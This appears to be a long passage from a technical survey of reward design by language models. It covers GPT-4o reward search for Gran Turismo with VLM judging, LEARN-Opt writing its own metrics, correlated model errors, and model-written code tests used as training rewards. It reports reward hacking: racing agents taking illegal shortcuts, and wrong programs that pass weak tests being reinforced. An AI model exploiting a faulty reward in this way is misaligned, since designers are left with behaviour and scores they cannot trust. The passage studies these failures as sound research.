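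GPT-4o writes ten reward functions per round. The system uses the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) to score them against the preferences from earlier rounds, then trains agents on the top five. Ma and colleagues compute TAC from the average reward per step because recordings differ in length, and they leave out the correction for ties that Muslimani and colleagues use.

Each of the five agents trains for 300 epochs, a fifth of the usual 1,500. A full run takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so a short run should take about two days. A search of four rounds has 20 short runs, which would take roughly 40 days on the same hardware.

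GPT-4.1 then compares all ten pairs of agents. Four laps take 10 to 30 minutes, so it receives only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner, at ten frames per second and with the game's data for each frame. The system cuts the recordings into 15-second clips, and GPT-4.1 describes and compares the two agents in each one. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better agent, with no option to call a tie. This process would miss a car pushing a rival off the road on the last lap. The opening lap is still a sensible choice, because most collisions in these races happen at the first corner, according to *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025).

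The Bradley-Terry model turns the ten verdicts into a ranking. It gives each agent a strength b, sets the probability that agent i beats agent j to bᵢ/(bᵢ + bⱼ), and finds the strengths that best fit the verdicts. When every pair meets exactly once, this gives the same order as counting wins, so a single verdict can decide the round. If agent A wins all four of its comparisons and agent B wins its other three, reversing the verdict between A and B makes B the winner.

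One of the researchers watches the winning agent and writes comments. GPT-4o receives these comments under the label "ground truth", along with the winner's reward code and the value of each reward term every 100 epochs. It can then change a weight or rewrite, remove or add a term. After four rounds, new agents train for the full 1,500 epochs on the last winner's reward.

### Grading by contact time and time off the track

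To grade a final agent, Ma and colleagues start it in last place in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They repeat the race 100 times and keep the middle half of the results by performance. As proxies for rules and sportsmanship, they measure how long the car touches other cars and how long it is off the track. If an agent exceeds the limit on either, they put it in last place wherever it finished.

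Ma and colleagues trained five GT Sophy agents with different seeds and set the limits at the highest contact time and the highest off-track time among them. As they point out, this favours GT Sophy, because all its agents pass by definition. It also makes the limits loose, since the worst of five agents sets each one. The champion-level racing paper had similarly limited contact time to a human champion's worst result. On the Sarthe track, the agent selected under that limit still spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did.

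The limit on off-track time exists because Ma and colleagues saw some agents gain places by taking illegal shortcuts. Those agents would have passed a test of contact time alone. As with Eureka's humanoid, the evaluation criteria covered the fault only after someone had watched the behaviour.

Since the search uses neither statistic to choose rewards, this test is more independent than Eureka's. But a car rammed from behind collects as much contact time as the car that hit it, a problem GT Sophy's engineers encountered in 2021. Keeping only the middle half of the races could also hide the crashes of an agent that causes a pile-up in one race out of ten and finishes far back as a result.

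Sony AI reports that agents trained only against the built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced GT Sophy, because the built-in drivers' behaviour varies too little to prepare an agent for other opponents. Avoiding collisions with the same built-in drivers is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would race against humans.

### Ten searches of each kind

Ma and colleagues ran the full system ten times and compared it with two reduced versions. The first writes a single reward per round, as Text2Reward does, so it needs no filter or VLM, but it keeps the human comments. The second keeps the filter and the VLM but replaces the human comments with a summary written by a language model.

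| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose agent stayed within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | | |
| Searches whose agent placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | | |
| Best agent's average distance from the leading car (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The clearest result is that the comments helped. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as large as 10 against 3 would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. Gaps as large as 10 against 8 or 3 against 1 would each arise by chance about half the time, so the benefit of trying several rewards per round is plausible but unproven.

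Without comments, the reward functions also diverged in performance from round to round. However, the test does not cleanly compare a person with a model, because the language model that wrote the substitute summary was told to stay objective and give no opinion on whether a behaviour was good or bad, while the researcher could say that the car was cutting corners. A model allowed to criticise might have done better. The commentator was also a team member who knew the game, so a designer with less experience of racing might have guided the search less well.

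Sony AI concludes from this work, in its retrospective, that reward design becomes automatable in structured settings where people can specify the objectives in language. The retrospective's example instruction, about driving fast, staying on the track and avoiding collisions, already names the main terms a reward would need. The instruction in the experiment was vaguer, and seven out of ten searches without human comments produced an agent that broke the limits. Ma and colleagues say that their system still relies on a person for consistent results.

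The distances in the last row overstate the search's typical performance, because they come from the best of ten agents, selected using the evaluation itself. All ten searches with the full system produced a valid agent, but only three produced an agent better than GT Sophy. The human expert is a single player with over 25 years of experience in the series who regularly ranks in the top 5%, well below the level of a world champion.

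### How often people agree

The VLM's verdicts replace the task metric, so the search depends on their quality. Ma and colleagues drew ten rounds at random from the main experiment, giving 100 pairs of agents. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs from video, with at least two people per pair. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 78.54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

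The table shows how often each judge agreed with a person. The last column is a calculation that assumes every pair has a right answer and everyone makes independent mistakes at the same rate. If a person is right with probability a, two people agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.785 when a is about 0.88.

| Judge | Agreement with a person | Share of pairs judged correctly, under the assumption |
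|---|---|---|
| Another person | 78.54% | 88% |
| VLM with video and game data | 74.14% | 82% |
| VLM with game data only | 71.48% | 78% |
| VLM with video only | 62.96% | 67% |

Under the assumption behind the last column, a judge who never made a mistake would agree with people 88% of the time, so the human rate is not an upper bound for the VLM, though Ma and colleagues write that it "can be seen as" one. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* reports a hybrid system for assigning diagnosis codes to medical records that agreed with one human annotator more closely than any other annotator did, with an F1 score of 78 on the training data against 74 for the closest human. *SemClinBr*, a paper on annotated clinical notes, quotes the view of Roberts and colleagues that agreement between annotators indicates how hard a task is and does not limit what a system can achieve.

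The human rate is a ceiling under a different assumption, that everyone agrees on 57% of the pairs and the other 43% are toss-ups, where each person chooses at random. Two people then agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the toss-ups, which again comes to 78.5%. No judge can beat that rate, because the choices on the toss-ups are unpredictable. Under this assumption, the VLM with video and data gets about 92% of the clear pairs right, and its disagreements with people on the toss-ups hardly matter, since either agent would do.

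Viewers can also disagree because they want different things. One may think a hard block is good defence and another that it is bad manners. Then there is no single ranking for a reward to be faithful to, and a measure built from pooled votes reflects an average that may match nobody's view. Muslimani and colleagues had six or seven people per task rate simulated robots, and they trained a separate reward model for each person. They leave reconciling several experts' preferences to future work.

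The published agreement rates don't show whether disagreements come from mistakes, toss-ups or differences in taste. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing the pattern of disagreements. For Gran Turismo, that would mean checking whether the disagreements fall on a few close pairs or on one person who judges differently from everybody else. Ma and colleagues don't report intervals either. Ten people labelled 20 to 30 pairs each, and the resulting 200 to 300 labels give a margin of error of at least 5 or 6 percentage points either way. The VLM could therefore be as good as a person or noticeably worse, and the measured benefit of less than 3 points from adding video to the game data could be due to chance.

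Judging from video alone, the VLM reached 63% and people reached 79%. Most of the VLM's usefulness in this system seems to come from the numbers that the game supplies. A designer who films a real robot without such data would probably get a result closer to 63%, at least with a model like GPT-4.1.

Errors in the labels also affect any score that uses them. If 82% of the VLM's labels are correct, a reward function that orders every pair as the designer would gets a TAC of only 0.64 against those labels, while one that matches every label, including the wrong ones, gets 1.

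### How much preference data the filter needs

In round one, the filter has no preferences to use, so the choice of five functions out of ten is arbitrary. It has 10 preferences in round two, 20 in round three and 30 in round four. With 10 preferences, the coefficient can take only 11 values, so candidates will often tie.

Small preference sets also give noisy scores. If one candidate would agree with 70% of a very long list of preferences and another with 60%, a sample of ten independent preferences puts the better candidate ahead about 59% of the time. With 100 preferences, this rises to about 92%.

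Ma and colleagues tested the filter with the 400 preferences from their ten searches. They drew random subsets of different sizes and computed the coefficient of every trained reward function on each subset. For each of the 400 preferences, they predicted that the VLM had preferred the agent whose reward function had the higher coefficient. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only when the subset had about 100 preferences or more.

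The test set of 400 preferences includes the ones used to compute the coefficient, which make up a quarter of the test when the subset is 100. This overlap probably makes the filter look better than it is. Suppose the subset includes a verdict that agent A drove better than agent B. Agent A was trained to maximise its own reward function, so that function will tend to give A's run the higher average, which agrees with the verdict and raises its coefficient. Agent B's function will tend to favour B's run, which disagrees with the verdict and lowers its coefficient. When the test then uses the coefficients to predict which of the two agents won, they already partly reflect that verdict.

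In actual use, the filter has a harder job because it must judge new functions before any agent has trained on them. No run in the preference set then comes from an agent that maximised the function being judged. The figure of 100 is therefore better read as a lower estimate for this task. It also applies to one game, one track and one VLM, and Muslimani and colleagues needed far less data in their grid world. A cleaner test would predict the verdicts in one search from the preferences of the other nine.

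Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably did not help much in their experiments. In that case, the full system essentially trains five more or less random candidates and lets the VLM pick one. Any advantage it has over writing one reward per round probably comes from the VLM's choice.

Collecting 100 preferences at ten per round would take ten rounds. Comparing every pair among 15 agents would give 105 at once but take about 30 days of machine time. Having a person rank recorded races before the search starts would use less machine time. In their own Gran Turismo experiments, Muslimani and colleagues got 118 preferences about aggressive and timid driving from 79 races, which experts ranked from video in groups of three to five. Ranking those races takes hours of viewing, but it provides human labels from the first round. The labels have to match the instruction, so a set about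 timid driving would not help a search for good sportsmanship.

### Similarity to the expert reward

Ma and colleagues could compare their generated reward functions with GT Sophy's reward, a reference that most designers lack. They recorded races by one agent at many stages of its training, ran every generated function on those recordings and correlated the results with GT Sophy's reward. This similarity had a correlation of −0.177 with the average finishing place of the agent trained on each function for 300 epochs.

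Places count from 0 for the winner to 19 for the last car, so a negative value means that agents trained on rewards closer to the expert's tended to finish better. The tendency is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in finishing place. It gives little support to Ma and colleagues, who take it as a further sign that rewards designed by people are not necessarily optimal, because the agents had trained for a fifth of the normal time and their places depend partly on how fast they learned. The similarity score is also a raw correlation, as in Eureka, and reward shaping can change that score without changing the best behaviour. The three searches that produced agents better than GT Sophy are more direct evidence that the expert reward can be improved on, at least by these statistics.

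The weak link shows that similarity to the expert reward would have been a poor way to choose between the candidates. The researchers found something similar when they used a successful generated reward as the reference. They took the final reward functions of two poor searches and adjusted only the weights until the rewards correlated almost perfectly with the reward from the best search. New agents trained on one of the adjusted rewards improved. Agents trained on the other finished in better places but collided more often than expected from the reference reward. Two rewards can therefore agree on nearly every recorded step and still train agents that drive differently.

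That adjustment worked as well as it did because the generated functions have very similar terms. All 200 functions that the researchers analysed reward progress in some form and penalise collisions and leaving the track, and 91% also have a term for smooth driving. GT Sophy's reward has the same kinds of terms. GPT-4o evidently could choose suitable terms for a racing reward even from a vague instruction, and its functions differed mainly in how much weight each term got. These weights matter. Although every function had a term for track limits, some agents still took shortcuts because they gained more reward than they lost.

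In 55% of the functions, the agent earns reward for staying near the centreline, a category that the researchers call optimal path following. This looks like a mistake, because racing drivers normally use the full width of the track. They enter a bend from the outside and cut close to the inside, since a wider curve allows a higher speed. Like the cup robot's `water_height`, the centreline is easy to mistake for the quantity that the designer cares about. GPT-4o may have meant the term as an early aid to staying on the road, but the weight would have to be small for the agent to learn a fast line.

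### Driving in reverse and drifting

The last two tasks had no expert reward because nobody had tried them with reinforcement learning in this game. One instruction was to "race as fast as possible in reverse at all times", and the other was to "race normally except the agent should drift as much as possible". Both added that the agent should otherwise obey motorsport rules. Drifting means sliding the car sideways through a bend under control, which usually loses time, and the instruction doesn't specify how much speed to give up for drifting.

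Ma and colleagues ran the system once for each task with the same settings as before. They report that a single search was enough to get the desired behaviour according to human evaluations, but do not say who the evaluators were, how many there were or what they compared. The project page by Ma, Seno and colleagues (2025) has a video of each agent. The claim is easy to believe for the car in reverse, because viewers can see which way it is pointing. It is much harder to judge by eye whether the other car drifts as much as it could. The study of human agreement used only the sportsmanship instruction, so it is also unknown how well the VLM picked the best drifter in each round.

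Both tasks could have had partial metrics. The game's data should give the share of a lap that a car spends travelling backwards and the angle at which it slides, and measuring the ordinary racing agent's slide angle too would show how much more the drifting agent slides. Ma and colleagues report neither figure and say they cannot comment on how close to optimal the two behaviours are.

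## LEARN-Opt: when the model also writes the metric

A language model could write the metric for a task that has none, such as the drifting car in Gran Turismo. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) describe LEARN-Opt, a reward search that does this. The designer supplies a description of the system and a one-sentence objective. Language models then write the reward functions and the metrics that score the trained agents, and pick the best reward function. Eureka, by contrast, needs a human-written metric and part of the simulator's source code.

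### Opening a drawer

One of the five tasks is "Open the cabinet door", in which a simulated robot arm pulls out a drawer. The system description covers the arm's nine motor commands, the 23 numbers it observes and the conditions that end a run.

A mapping agent, which is a language model with a narrow prompt, uses the description to list what each entry in the data represents, such as the drawer's position or a joint's speed. Another agent uses the list, the description and the objective to write eight reward functions. Basic tests check that each function runs and returns output of the right type and shape. LEARN-Opt then trains a policy on each function and saves the recorded runs as tables with named columns.

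Next, a planner agent reasons about how a good policy should behave and proposes a measurement. A coder agent implements the proposal in Python, tries it on the recorded data and writes an accompanying ranking function. LEARN-Opt repeats this until it has three "analysers", each of which votes for one of the eight policies. Three votes over eight candidates can leave no majority. The winning reward and its metric values go back to the reward-writing agent, which writes variations on that reward. The analysers stay the same in all later rounds.

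Cardenoso and Caarls also wrote their own drawer metric to grade the final results, the share of time steps at which the drawer is open by at least 0.35. The table below compares this metric with two invented ones that a planner could plausibly propose from the same description. One invented robot opens the drawer to 0.36 at step 100 and holds it there until step 500. The other pulls harder, so its drawer passes 0.35 at step 100 and 0.39 four steps later. According to the description, the simulator resets the scene at 0.39.

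| Metric | Robot that holds the drawer | Robot that pulls it further |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with the drawer at 0.35 or more (human-written) | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Whether the drawer ever reaches 0.35 (invented) | 1 | 1 |
| Furthest position of the drawer (invented) | 0.36 | 0.39 |

All three are fair readings of "Open the cabinet door", but they give different results. The human-written metric scores the robot that holds the drawer much higher, mostly because of the reset, so a generated metric can differ from it and still be faithful to the sentence.

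The planner doesn't have to work out what counts as open, because the description already defines a successful run as one that passes 0.35. The description for the pole-balancing task defines upright as a pole angle of zero, and the human metric for that task is the average squared error of the pole angle. Cardenoso and Caarls compiled these descriptions from public documentation and the simulator's source code. LEARN-Opt saves the designer from writing metric code, but for these tasks a person had already described much of the metric in words.

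### Ten searches against Eureka

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each task, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. Each run had five rounds of eight candidates. They then trained new policies on each run's final reward with four random seeds not used in the search, and scored the policies with the human-written metrics.

| Task and human metric | Original reward | Eureka, average of 10 | LEARN-Opt, average of 10 | Eureka, best of 10 | LEARN-Opt, best of 10 |
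|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Drawer: share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

LEARN-Opt has the higher best result on three tasks and Eureka on two, while Eureka has the higher average on three and LEARN-Opt on two. Most of the gaps are small compared with the spread between searches, so "comparable" is a fair summary. This is a good result for LEARN-Opt, because Eureka used the evaluation metrics to guide its search and LEARN-Opt did not.

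However, the average search with either system produced a worse reward than the original on all five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a designer has to run the search several times and take the best result, which they identified using the human-written metrics. A designer without such a metric would have ten rewards, most of them worse than a hand-written one, and no tested way of telling which to keep. A vote by the analysers on the ten finalists might work, but the comparison doesn't include one. The evidence therefore supports the claim that LEARN-Opt can run a search without a human metric, but not that a designer can get the best-of-ten figures without one. Those figures also slightly overstate both systems' performance, because the comparison used the same four training runs to select the best reward and to grade it.

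Cardenoso and Caarls also used human metrics to help set up the analysers. In 150 batches of trained candidates, they checked how often the analysers chose the one that the human metric ranked first. Agreement improved as they added analysers, up to about three, and fell when each analyser used more metrics, so they settled on three analysers with one metric each. They ran this test on the ant, humanoid and drawer tasks, three of the five in the main comparison.

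To measure more directly how much the generated metrics hurt performance, Cardenoso and Caarls replaced LEARN-Opt's analysers with the human metrics and kept the rest of the system. The quadcopter's average distance from its goal fell from 0.75 to 0.46, and the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01. Each change is about two standard errors, which is suggestive for ten searches. The ant's results also varied much less between searches. Since generated rewards differ widely in quality, as in the MiniGrid study, one bad choice by the analysers can greatly reduce performance. The humanoid and drawer results barely changed, and the pole result got worse.

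On the drawer task, where the metric came from made almost no difference (0.15 against 0.16), yet LEARN-Opt did better than Eureka. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure to the source code in its prompt, which didn't match the objective well. LEARN-Opt's lead probably comes from the written description.

### Metrics that people help to define

Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, rely more on people for the metric. They point out that a user writes the task description while an expert writes the success test, and that the two may contradict each other. In their system, GPT-4 reads both, along with the environment, and rewrites the description to a fixed template that covers the robots and objects, the goal states, the starting conditions and what may happen after the goal is reached. GPT-4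 then writes rewards from this text in a separate conversation that never includes the success code.

On the 20 two-handed tasks from Eureka's evaluation, the rewards did better than Eureka's on nine, about the same on five and slightly worse on six. In tests on four tasks, rewriting the description brought only a marginal gain, and most of the improvement came from other parts of the system, such as a table of which variables earlier rewards had used and how well those rewards had worked.

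The formula printed for the rewriting step outputs only a new description, so the step brings the user's text closer to the expert's code. In DoorOpenInward, the official sentence describes closing a door, but the success test seems to require an open one. Rewriting the description would remove this contradiction without establishing which of the two the designer meant. Showing the conflict to a person would settle that quickly.

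If a task has no success test, GPT-4 writes one, using the description and success code of another task in the same environment as an example. The example should prevent some misreadings because it shows how an expert used the environment's variables. Heng and colleagues describe the resulting functions as expert-level, but all 20 tasks in their comparison come with a success test, so the comparison doesn't check this claim.

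### The same misreading twice

Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that when a coding agent tests its own programs, the code and tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. The argument applies equally to a model that writes both a reward and its metric.

Suppose the model that misread `water_height` as the depth of water in the cup also writes the cup robot's metric. It might count a run as clean if `water_height` is no lower at the end than at the start. The metric would repeat the reward's mistake, failing a robot that sets a full cup on the table and passing one that spills the water and stops short. The reward and the metric would agree closely, and a designer who looked only at the scores would think the search had succeeded.

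In LEARN-Opt, such an error could enter both the rewards and the metrics in several ways. The agent that writes the rewards and the agent that codes the metrics use the same list of variable names, so a wrong name in the list affects both. They also rely on the same description, which can be wrong. The published description of the humanoid gives the length of its observation list as 36, which is the ant's figure, but the entries it names add up to 75. Forward speed comes near the start of the list, so this mistake probably did little harm.

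Suppose the model overlooks a given requirement 20% of the time when it writes a reward and 20% of the time when it writes a metric. If the two omissions are independent, both happen in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, and the metric catches the 16% in which only the reward omits the requirement. If they always coincide, the omission goes undetected in 20% of cases.

The omissions can coincide even if the two conversations share no text. A model that always omits the same one of five requirements and always includes the other four also has an average miss rate of 20%, and its second attempt will omit the same requirement as its first.

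The 4% figure applies to one reward checked by one metric, and the risk is higher in a search. Suppose LEARN-Opt's metric ignores spills, and each of the eight rewards in a round independently has a 20% chance of ignoring them too. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A robot trained on that reward can hurry, so it will probably get the best score. Since the metric ignores spills 20% of the time, the fault gets through in about 0.2 × 83% = 17% of searches, only slightly less often than the metric ignores spills. Independent errors therefore help much less when the metric chooses among many candidates.

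### Measurements of shared error

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

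Some models also marked the others, using their own answers as the key. A marker gives credit for wrong answers it shares, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also marked down better models for correct answers that differed from its own. A generated metric can fail in the same two ways. One that doesn't count spills passes a careless robot and gives a careful one a low score for being slow.

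Program code is closer to reward functions than multiple-choice questions are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems and recorded which tests each program failed. In about 66% of pairs, both programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the share rose to about 72%. Failures overlapped more between programs from the same model than between programs from different models, while changing the prompt made almost no difference.

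Two programs can fail the same test because it is hard, so shared failures do not prove a shared misunderstanding. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. They also inspected faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. Their problems were stated precisely and had one correct behaviour. An objective like "open the cabinet door" leaves more to interpretation, so models could share more mistakes there, although these results do not measure that directly.

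High confidence doesn't rule out a shared mistake either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested models on 46 graduate-level science questions and found six that GPT-4.1 and all the Claude models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. With so few questions, the overlap was not statistically significant.

### More analysers, other models and earlier metrics

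LEARN-Opt's three analysers are meant to compensate for a single poor metric. If each of three metrics independently overlooks a requirement 20% of the time, at least two of them do so in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases. Nogueira and colleagues found that majority voting among three programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, and 27% when they came from the same model. If the same shares held for metrics, three analysers from one model would miss the requirement about 17% of the time, and three from different models about 16%. Extrapolating from programs to metrics is rough, but it suggests that voting mainly removes random slips. The improvement that Cardenoso and Caarls found with up to three analysers is consistent with that.

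The evidence for using a different model to write the metric is weaker than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more than other pairs, so choosing a model from another company removes little of the overlap. The choice of pair matters more. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped far less than those of two weaker models. Cardenoso and Caarls tried seven set-ups of LEARN-Opt, and only the one that used GPT-4.1 nano for rewards and the stronger GPT-4.1 mini for metrics found a humanoid reward better than the original. This is a single best result, and both models come from OpenAI, so the improvement may reflect a better metric writer rather than a more independent one.

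Sion and April tested separation in a pre-registered experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services from written specifications, along with its own tests. Other conversations, with no access to the first, then wrote tests for the same services. The researchers planted 46 faults and counted how many each set of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
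| The model that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| Same model, new conversation, specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, new conversation, specification and program | 93.7% |
| Same model, new conversation, specification first and then the program | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and then the program | 85.1% |

A new conversation with the same model found more faults than the original conversation did, and switching to another company's model brought no gain. Since the experiment used only one pair of models, GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. The experiment also provides little evidence about shared misreadings, because every program Claude Sonnet 5.5 delivered was correct. The new conversations tested behaviour that the original conversation had implemented correctly but left untested.

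The results on fixing the metric before seeing the reward are mixed. Tests written from the specification alone found slightly fewer faults than tests written with the program in view. But Sion and April had deliberately left some points of one specification open, and only conversations that started without the program raised any of them. In four of five runs, the specification-only conversation asked what "case-insensitive" should mean outside the basic Latin alphabet. Neither the program's author nor the conversation that saw the program from the start asked this. Existing code probably makes one interpretation look settled.

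LEARN-Opt already separates the two to some extent. Its planner works from the description and the objective, and the metrics stay fixed after the first round. But the system has no step for asking the designer about open questions. For the drawer, one such question would be whether the robot should hold it open or pull it out as far as it goes, and the three metrics in the example differ on this point.

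Detecting an error shared by the reward and the metric requires a standard independent of both. In its experiments on small programs, *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) judges the final code with hand-written tests that no model sees. The researchers deliberately made these tests broader than the list of rules behind the generated tests, so they can expose requirements that the list leaves out. The human metrics used to grade LEARN-Opt served a similar purpose, but each measured only one quantity. The humanoid metric measures forward speed and, like Eureka's distance metric, ignores gait.

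## Model-written tests and checkers as rewards for language models

Language models also learn from reward code. In programming tasks, the model being trained reads a problem statement and writes a program, and a script runs the program on a set of test inputs. If every output is correct, the model gets a reward. Here the problem statement is the instruction, the whole answer is the trajectory, and the reward comes once, at the end. Researchers call the code or model that accepts or rejects an answer a verifier.

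Competition sites such as Codeforces mostly keep their tests private, so researchers ask a language model to write tests from the problem statement. If the model misreads the statement, the reward is faulty, as it was for the cup robot when `water_height` was misread. Unlike the robot tasks, competition programming has a large stock of programs that a site has already judged right or wrong. Researchers can run the generated tests on these programs to measure how often the reward is wrong.

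### What a test suite has to get right

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses topological sorting as an example. A program has to list a set of jobs so that each job comes after the ones it depends on. A test suite for this problem contains inputs, expected outputs and a checker, a function that determines whether the program's output counts as correct.

If a test input for a job-ordering problem contains two jobs that depend on each other, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense. If every input is tiny, a program that is far too slow passes. If the checker compares text character by character, it rejects every valid order except the one the reference program printed. About a quarter of the 26,600 problems that He, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected for *HARDTESTGEN* need a special checker for reasons like this.

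Wang, Liu and colleagues give a reward of +1 to a program that passes every test and −1 to any other, while He and colleagues give 1 and 0.

### Two error rates

A test suite's false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that fail it, and its false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect programs that pass. Papers often report the complements, called the true positive rate (correct programs accepted) and the true negative rate (incorrect programs rejected).

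Suppose the tests accept 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and the model being trained writes a correct program 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 programs, 300 are correct and 285 of those pass. The other 700 are wrong and 70 of those pass. So 355 programs earn the reward, and about 20% of them are wrong. That share depends heavily on how often the model writes correct programs.

| Trainee's programs that are right | Right programs rewarded, per 1,000 | Wrong programs rewarded, per 1,000 | Share of rewards that go to wrong programs |
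|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 30% | 285 | 70 | 20% |
| 60% | 570 | 40 | 7% |

The tests are identical in all three rows. The reward is least reliable on the problems that are hardest for the trainee, where the trainee has the most to learn.

GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, makes this worse. It samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight programs pass, each gets a normalized reward of +1.73. If only one passes, it gets +2.65. A wrong program that passes while the other seven fail is therefore reinforced more strongly than either of two correct programs that pass on an easier problem.

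A false rejection usually does less damage than a false acceptance. If the tests reject all eight programs, every reward is the same, so the adjustments are zero and the trainee learns nothing from that problem. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of models that write formal correctness conditions from descriptions, notes that people often consider false acceptance the more dangerous error.

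### Counting errors with programs already judged

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, a widely used dataset with many tests made by randomly changing existing inputs. According to the paper, the extra tests and some filtering cut the dataset's estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues checked the dataset on a much larger scale. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem, kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each, and ran all 1.72 million programs. On more than 4,000 of these problems, at most 10% of the correct programs passed the CodeContests tests. The two main causes were invalid inputs and missing checkers for problems with several correct answers. Of the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests, 67% met the constraints in the problem statements. *CodeHacker* (2026) found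 about 71% using its own validity check on 2,000 problems.

To build better tests, Wang, Liu and colleagues have one language model write a program that generates inputs and another write a validator, a program that checks each input against the problem statement. The first model corrects any violations the validator finds. A program known to be correct then computes the expected outputs. This almost doubled the number of problems whose tests accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of incorrect ones.

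The validator can also be wrong. Errors in its code are easy to detect because they will probably make it reject the sample inputs in the problem statement. But if the model overlooked a constraint, the samples still pass, and Wang, Liu and colleagues have no automatic check for that. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) gives an example in which the generated input describes a tree whose edge lengths cannot all be whole numbers. The validator doesn't check this, so the test rejects correct answers from Qwen3-32B.

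He et al. focus on wrong programs that look right. In one example, the task is to compute the total distance from every point of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is very slow on a tree that forms a single long chain, but random trees are shallow, so random inputs almost never expose the flaw. He et al. therefore ask GPT-4o to describe flawed programs for each problem, work out where those would fail, and write code that generates such inputs. Up to eight human-written programs compute the outputs, and a test is kept only if at least two of them largely agree.

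They evaluated the tests on programs with official verdicts from the competition sites. The table gives percentages averaged over difficulty levels. TACO is an older dataset for which a model wrote the inputs directly.

| Tests | 7B model: accepted programs that are right | 7B model: right programs accepted | People: accepted programs that are right | People: right programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
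| TACO | 61.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 | 86.0 | 77.9 | 86.3 |
| New tests, only inputs written directly by GPT-4o | 42.4 | 92.3 | 62.7 | 94.2 |
| New tests, complete | 79.2 | 91.7 | 79.1 | 93.0 |

Inputs that GPT-4o writes out directly are small and simple. They rarely reject a right program, but more than half of the 7B model's programs that they accept are wrong. The complete set does much better on programs by language models, but on programs by people, TACO's tests are slightly ahead in the first of the two measures. He and colleagues attribute the difference to slow programs, which made up 30% of the wrong programs written by models and 15% of those written by people. Models generally struggle to catch slow programs. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1 exposed 42% of the programs with wrong answers but 21% of those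 that exceeded the time limit.

Adding tests of the same quality risks rejecting more correct programs, because a program has to pass every test. If each test independently had a 0.5% chance of being invalid, a correct program would pass 25 tests 88% of the time but 98 tests only 61% of the time. Real errors cluster on certain problems, so the loss is smaller, but *CodeContests-O* (2026) found that adding more tests to CodeContests+ caught more wrong programs and also rejected more correct ones.

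Better tests also seem to train better models, though the evidence is thinner. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a 32B model on each dataset, and its success rate on hard problems from a separate benchmark was 34.0% with the new tests and 32.9% with the old ones. He and colleagues trained a 4B model on about 5,000 problems. On the first attempt, it solved 38.5% of 105 benchmark problems before training, 39.4% after training on their tests, and 37.0% after training on TACO's. The difference between the two trained models is two or three problems. With ten attempts per problem, the gap was wider, at 64.8% against 57.1%.

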